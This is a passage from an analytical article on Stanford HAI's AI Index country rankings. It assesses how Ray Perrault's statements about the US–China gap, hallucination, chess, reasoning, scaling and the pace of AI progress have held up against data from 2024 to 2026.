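HAI answers doubts about the weights by letting users choose their own. The online tool has a slider for every pillar and indicator, and Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* presents the default weights as the team's assessment. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), research director Vanessa Parli says that people have different views of what defines a country's standing in AI, "so we built that flexibility into the system".

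This is a good answer for an analyst who cares mainly about, say, research and infrastructure. It is less helpful to people who see the ranking in a headline, because newspapers report the default. The sliders also can't undo the median filling, the rescaling or the choice of indicators, which is what changed between the releases. One suggestion is to let users test other ways of filling gaps, and there are plans to offer averages over three or five years so that one unusual year matters less.

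An older approach avoided the difficulty by letting readers set the parameters themselves. Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces a description, apparently from an earlier version, that calls single rankings of countries "notoriously tricky". That approach was more cautious, but a tool without a default ranking would have attracted far less attention.

### The gap between the United States and China

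When the 2024 release came out, Perrault said that the gap between the United States and China "is actually widening", citing the much greater amount of money the United States was putting into creating and funding companies. Later figures support him on investment. American private investment was 8.7 times China's in 2023 and 23 times China's in 2025. The United States also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025, while China had 161.

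The tool's own scores are weaker evidence because the 2024 and 2025 releases used different sets of indicators. The American lead was 29.9 points for 2023 in the 2024 release and 41.7 points for 2024 in the 2025 release, but the increase could be partly or wholly an effect of the new method. Different countries also led on individual indicators at the time of Perrault's remark. In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable models to China's 15, while China granted nearly three times as many AI patents.

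Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) then reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The American model scored 1,503 points and the Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score.

A percentage is an awkward way to express this lead. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which the difference between two scores predicts who wins and the ratio has no meaning. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the lead would become 8.4% with no change in the votes. Under the standard rating formula, a 39-point lead is a small but real advantage, meaning that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, ignoring ties.

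Perrault's remark and the Arena result can both be right. Investment over a year funds a whole industry of thousands of companies, most of which never train a leading model. The Arena gap compares the answers of one model from each country at one moment. A country can come close on Arena with a few strong laboratories, especially if they rely on state funds or a parent company's profits, which private investment figures miss. Voters' preferences are also a narrow test of ability, and two models that are nearly level on Arena may be further apart on long software tasks.

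## What Perrault has said about AI progress, and how it has held up

Perrault's remark about the United States and China concerned investment, which the Index counts every year, so later editions could confirm it. Most of his other public statements are about what AI can do, and they are harder to check because he made them in interviews and on panels, usually without a number or a date. He and Yolanda Gil also signed messages for the 2025 and 2026 editions, but joint messages on behalf of a report are weaker evidence of what either of them thinks.

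### 2017: what the public believed

When the first Index came out, Perrault told *The New York Times* that people outside the field think "we know how to do far more than we do now". The Verge's *Artificial intelligence isn’t as clever as we think*, from the same week, presented the remark alongside the report's findings. Computers got 3% of images wrong in a well-known object recognition test, compared with 5% for people, and some systems transcribed speech as accurately as people did. But those systems could not recognize sarcasm or jokes in the words they transcribed. Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017). A computer trained for one of these tasks could do little else and could not adapt if the task changed slightly.

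Perrault was right about the technology. Nobody in 2017 could build one program that held a conversation, wrote software and solved mathematics problems, as ordinary chatbots do now. Their later success does not count against him, because he was describing AI at the time and made no prediction. His claim about the public is more doubtful, because he cited no survey and the public opinion data in the Index's country-ranking tool begin only in 2020.

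### 2024: false answers and chess

SRI published its profile of Perrault soon after the 2024 edition appeared on 15 April. The writer paraphrased several of his points, including those on planning and the supply of training data, so the wording may not be his.

Perrault's first complaint was that language models give false answers, which researchers call hallucination. He had asked ChatGPT to summarize his career, and it "got two or three things very clearly wrong". Hallucination was still a serious problem two years later. The responsible AI chapter of the 2026 Index reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models on a new accuracy benchmark.

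Test designers choose difficult questions on purpose, so these rates do not mean that up to 94% of what a chatbot writes is false. Some also calculate the rate only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On such a test, a model gets a high rate by guessing instead of declining to answer. The wide range of rates suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably, but that many had not done so.

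His second complaint was that language models were "still way worse at chess than the simple programs that run on your phone". He found this surprising, since the models must have been trained on many chess games. His description was fair in 2024, though the comparison is demanding, because a good chess program on a phone can beat the world champion. Such a program examines a huge number of possible continuations before each move. A language model has to work through them in text, which is far slower, so the chess program probably still wins.

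Chess is a poor guide to general progress, however, because a specialized program can excel at it and be useless at everything else. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is more informative because the games in that test are unfamiliar to the models.

### 2024 and 2025: planning and reasoning

SRI's profile also lists planning and symbolic reasoning among the things language models lack. Perrault explained the point about reasoning on 17 July 2025, at a panel the University of Southern California hosted on the Index. Lee, in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*, quotes him as saying that the models "fail on reasoning problems", by which he meant problems that require applying rules systematically, whatever their size.

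Perrault gave the example of multiplying two 20-digit numbers. A child with a pencil can learn to do it, he said, while language models manage small numbers but fail more often as the numbers grow. He thought the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, "just break a little further along".

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. The school method for two 20-digit numbers takes 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. Suppose a model gets each multiplication right with probability *p*, makes its errors independently and never checks its work. Then:

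Probability that all 400 are right = *p*^400

With *p* = 99%, the chance of getting every step right is only 1.8%. With *p* = 99.9% it is 67%, but it falls to 20% for 40-digit numbers, which need 1,600 multiplications. Greater accuracy lets a model handle longer numbers, but it will still usually fail once they are long enough. The child would also nearly always fail with one slip in every hundred steps. People get long calculations right by checking them, and a model can do the same by checking its work or using a calculator.

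Perrault described one such remedy, in which a language model translates a question into a formal database query, passes it to a database program that follows exact rules, and puts the result into its answer. He agreed with those who want a single system that does everything, but said researchers had not managed to build one. Until they do, he added, "forget about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work). He said a system that can't reason is "not even close" to AGI.

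This has held up badly. Four days after the panel, Google announced Gemini Deep Think's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

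The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters more for deciding who had the idea than for testing Perrault's claim, which was about following rules correctly through a long problem. The proof tests that claim because one invalid step would have ruined it.

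A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, and AI was central to that result too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, counts the proof among the events that unsettled many people in the AI industry. A few famous successes might give a false picture, but a broader count also shows rapid progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

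A defender of Perrault could cite computer-checked proofs as support for his remedy, because a proof checker follows exact rules, as a database program does, and rejects any invalid step. But the AI agents had to find the good steps, which a checker can't do. Gemini Deep Think also wrote its Olympiad solutions in ordinary language, which a checker can't read.

A narrower version of his claim is still plausible. A language model without a calculator or a way to check its work will probably fail on a large enough multiplication. A bank that needs exact totals should have the model call a program that computes them. But the general claim that these systems fail at reasoning is no longer true, and his argument that they are nowhere near AGI depended on that claim. Perrault does not appear to have given a date for AGI or to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.

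The point about planning has held up in a similar way. Models could hardly complete METR's day-long tasks even half the time without planning, but bad plans could explain many of their failures.

### 2024: data, cost and "the same fundamental algorithms"

In the SRI profile, Perrault doubted that building bigger models would fix their faults. Developers were already training some models on nearly the whole internet, so the datasets could not grow much. Training had also become extremely expensive, at an estimated $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If developers kept using "the same fundamental algorithms we've got now", he said, the spending would not "solve fundamental problems".

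The strongest support for this view comes from the third AI100 report, which a panel of 12 experts published on 10 November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the report's first main conclusion is that scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, produced the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now running into limits on both. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

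The profile recommends small models, which SRI was itself developing in 2024, so it helps that people outside SRI reached a similar conclusion. They had ties to the Index, though, which grew out of AI100. Toby Walsh of UNSW Sydney belonged to both the AI100 panel and the Index's 2026 steering committee. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, has also long been skeptical about AI investment. In a 2017 comment on the first Index, which MIT Technology Review quoted, he wrote that there was "clearly, an AI bubble".

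By contrast, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists as its first conclusion that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. METR published its figures on the rapid growth of time horizons ten days after the AI100 report. Neither finding shows that developers have plenty of new text to train on, and both are compatible with the AI100 panel's view that progress now depends more on the computing a model does while it answers.

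But that is also a way of using more computing power. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work on Navier–Stokes, or about 100 years for a single agent. Perrault was probably right that the supply of internet text would become a constraint, but progress did not slow.

His statement about algorithms is harder to judge because it was conditional. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, five months after the Index edition that Perrault was discussing. To build such a model, developers start with an ordinary language model and add reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that succeeded.

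This is arguably a new algorithm in Perrault's sense, because the model learns from success instead of imitation, and its own attempts provide training material that is not on the internet. If so, developers did what he thought necessary, and his prediction about the old methods was never tested.

It is arguably the same algorithm, because every main part existed when he spoke. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017, and OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train ChatGPT. Perrault's own comments in July 2025 support this reading, since he treated reasoning models as slightly better versions of the same thing, which "still break in the same way". If he was right, the 2026 mathematics results are strong evidence against his prediction. They do not completely refute it, because he also had false answers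 in mind, and those persist.

### 2024: measuring responsible AI

Perrault has said that policymakers need measures of fairness, privacy and security in order to regulate AI. Taken literally, this is too strong, because American states passed many AI laws while developers published hardly any comparable results on these qualities. He more likely meant that legislators need such measures to regulate well, which is reasonable. A legislator can ban discriminatory hiring software without a benchmark, but a regulator needs some way to measure discrimination to tell whether one product discriminates more than another.

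He also predicted that "we're going to get better at asking these kinds of questions". In 2026, Stanford HAI found that responsible AI benchmarking was increasing but not keeping up with new systems and their use. In July 2026, Gil told Ballon (2026), in *AI in 2026*, that companies' reporting on safety and reliability was "far less consistent" than their reporting on performance. So researchers have more questions to ask than in 2024, but developers still don't answer most of them.

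### 2025 and 2026: the pace of progress

The messages Perrault signed with Gil are more enthusiastic than his own remarks. In their message for the 2025 edition, which Stanford HAI published that spring, they write that AI is "no longer just a story of what's possible". The same edition reports that in about a year the best scores rose by 48.9 percentage points on the science test GPQA and 67.3 points on SWE-bench. A few months later, Perrault told the panel that the models could not reason. He may have seen no conflict, since a model can improve greatly on a fixed test and still fail on larger problems.

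The 2026 message, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, says that AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years. It also warns that the field is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt".

That April, Perrault told SRI that after working in AI since the 1970s, he was "both surprised and not surprised" by its current state. He said researchers had long recognized that AI could change the world, but the pace of the past several years "isn't something we could have anticipated".

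The AI100 panel concluded that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026. Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after scoring 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, about a third of what models had achieved by September.

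The leaders of AI companies were the exception, as Todd found their forecasts only slightly too optimistic. Some people did foresee roughly this pace, at least over those 18 months, so "could not have anticipated" is too strong. But outsiders had good reason to distrust these forecasts, because they also helped the companies raise money. Perrault had access to some of the best data on AI, and he too underestimated its progress. In July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, he told the audience that AI was not even close to general intelligence because it could not reason.
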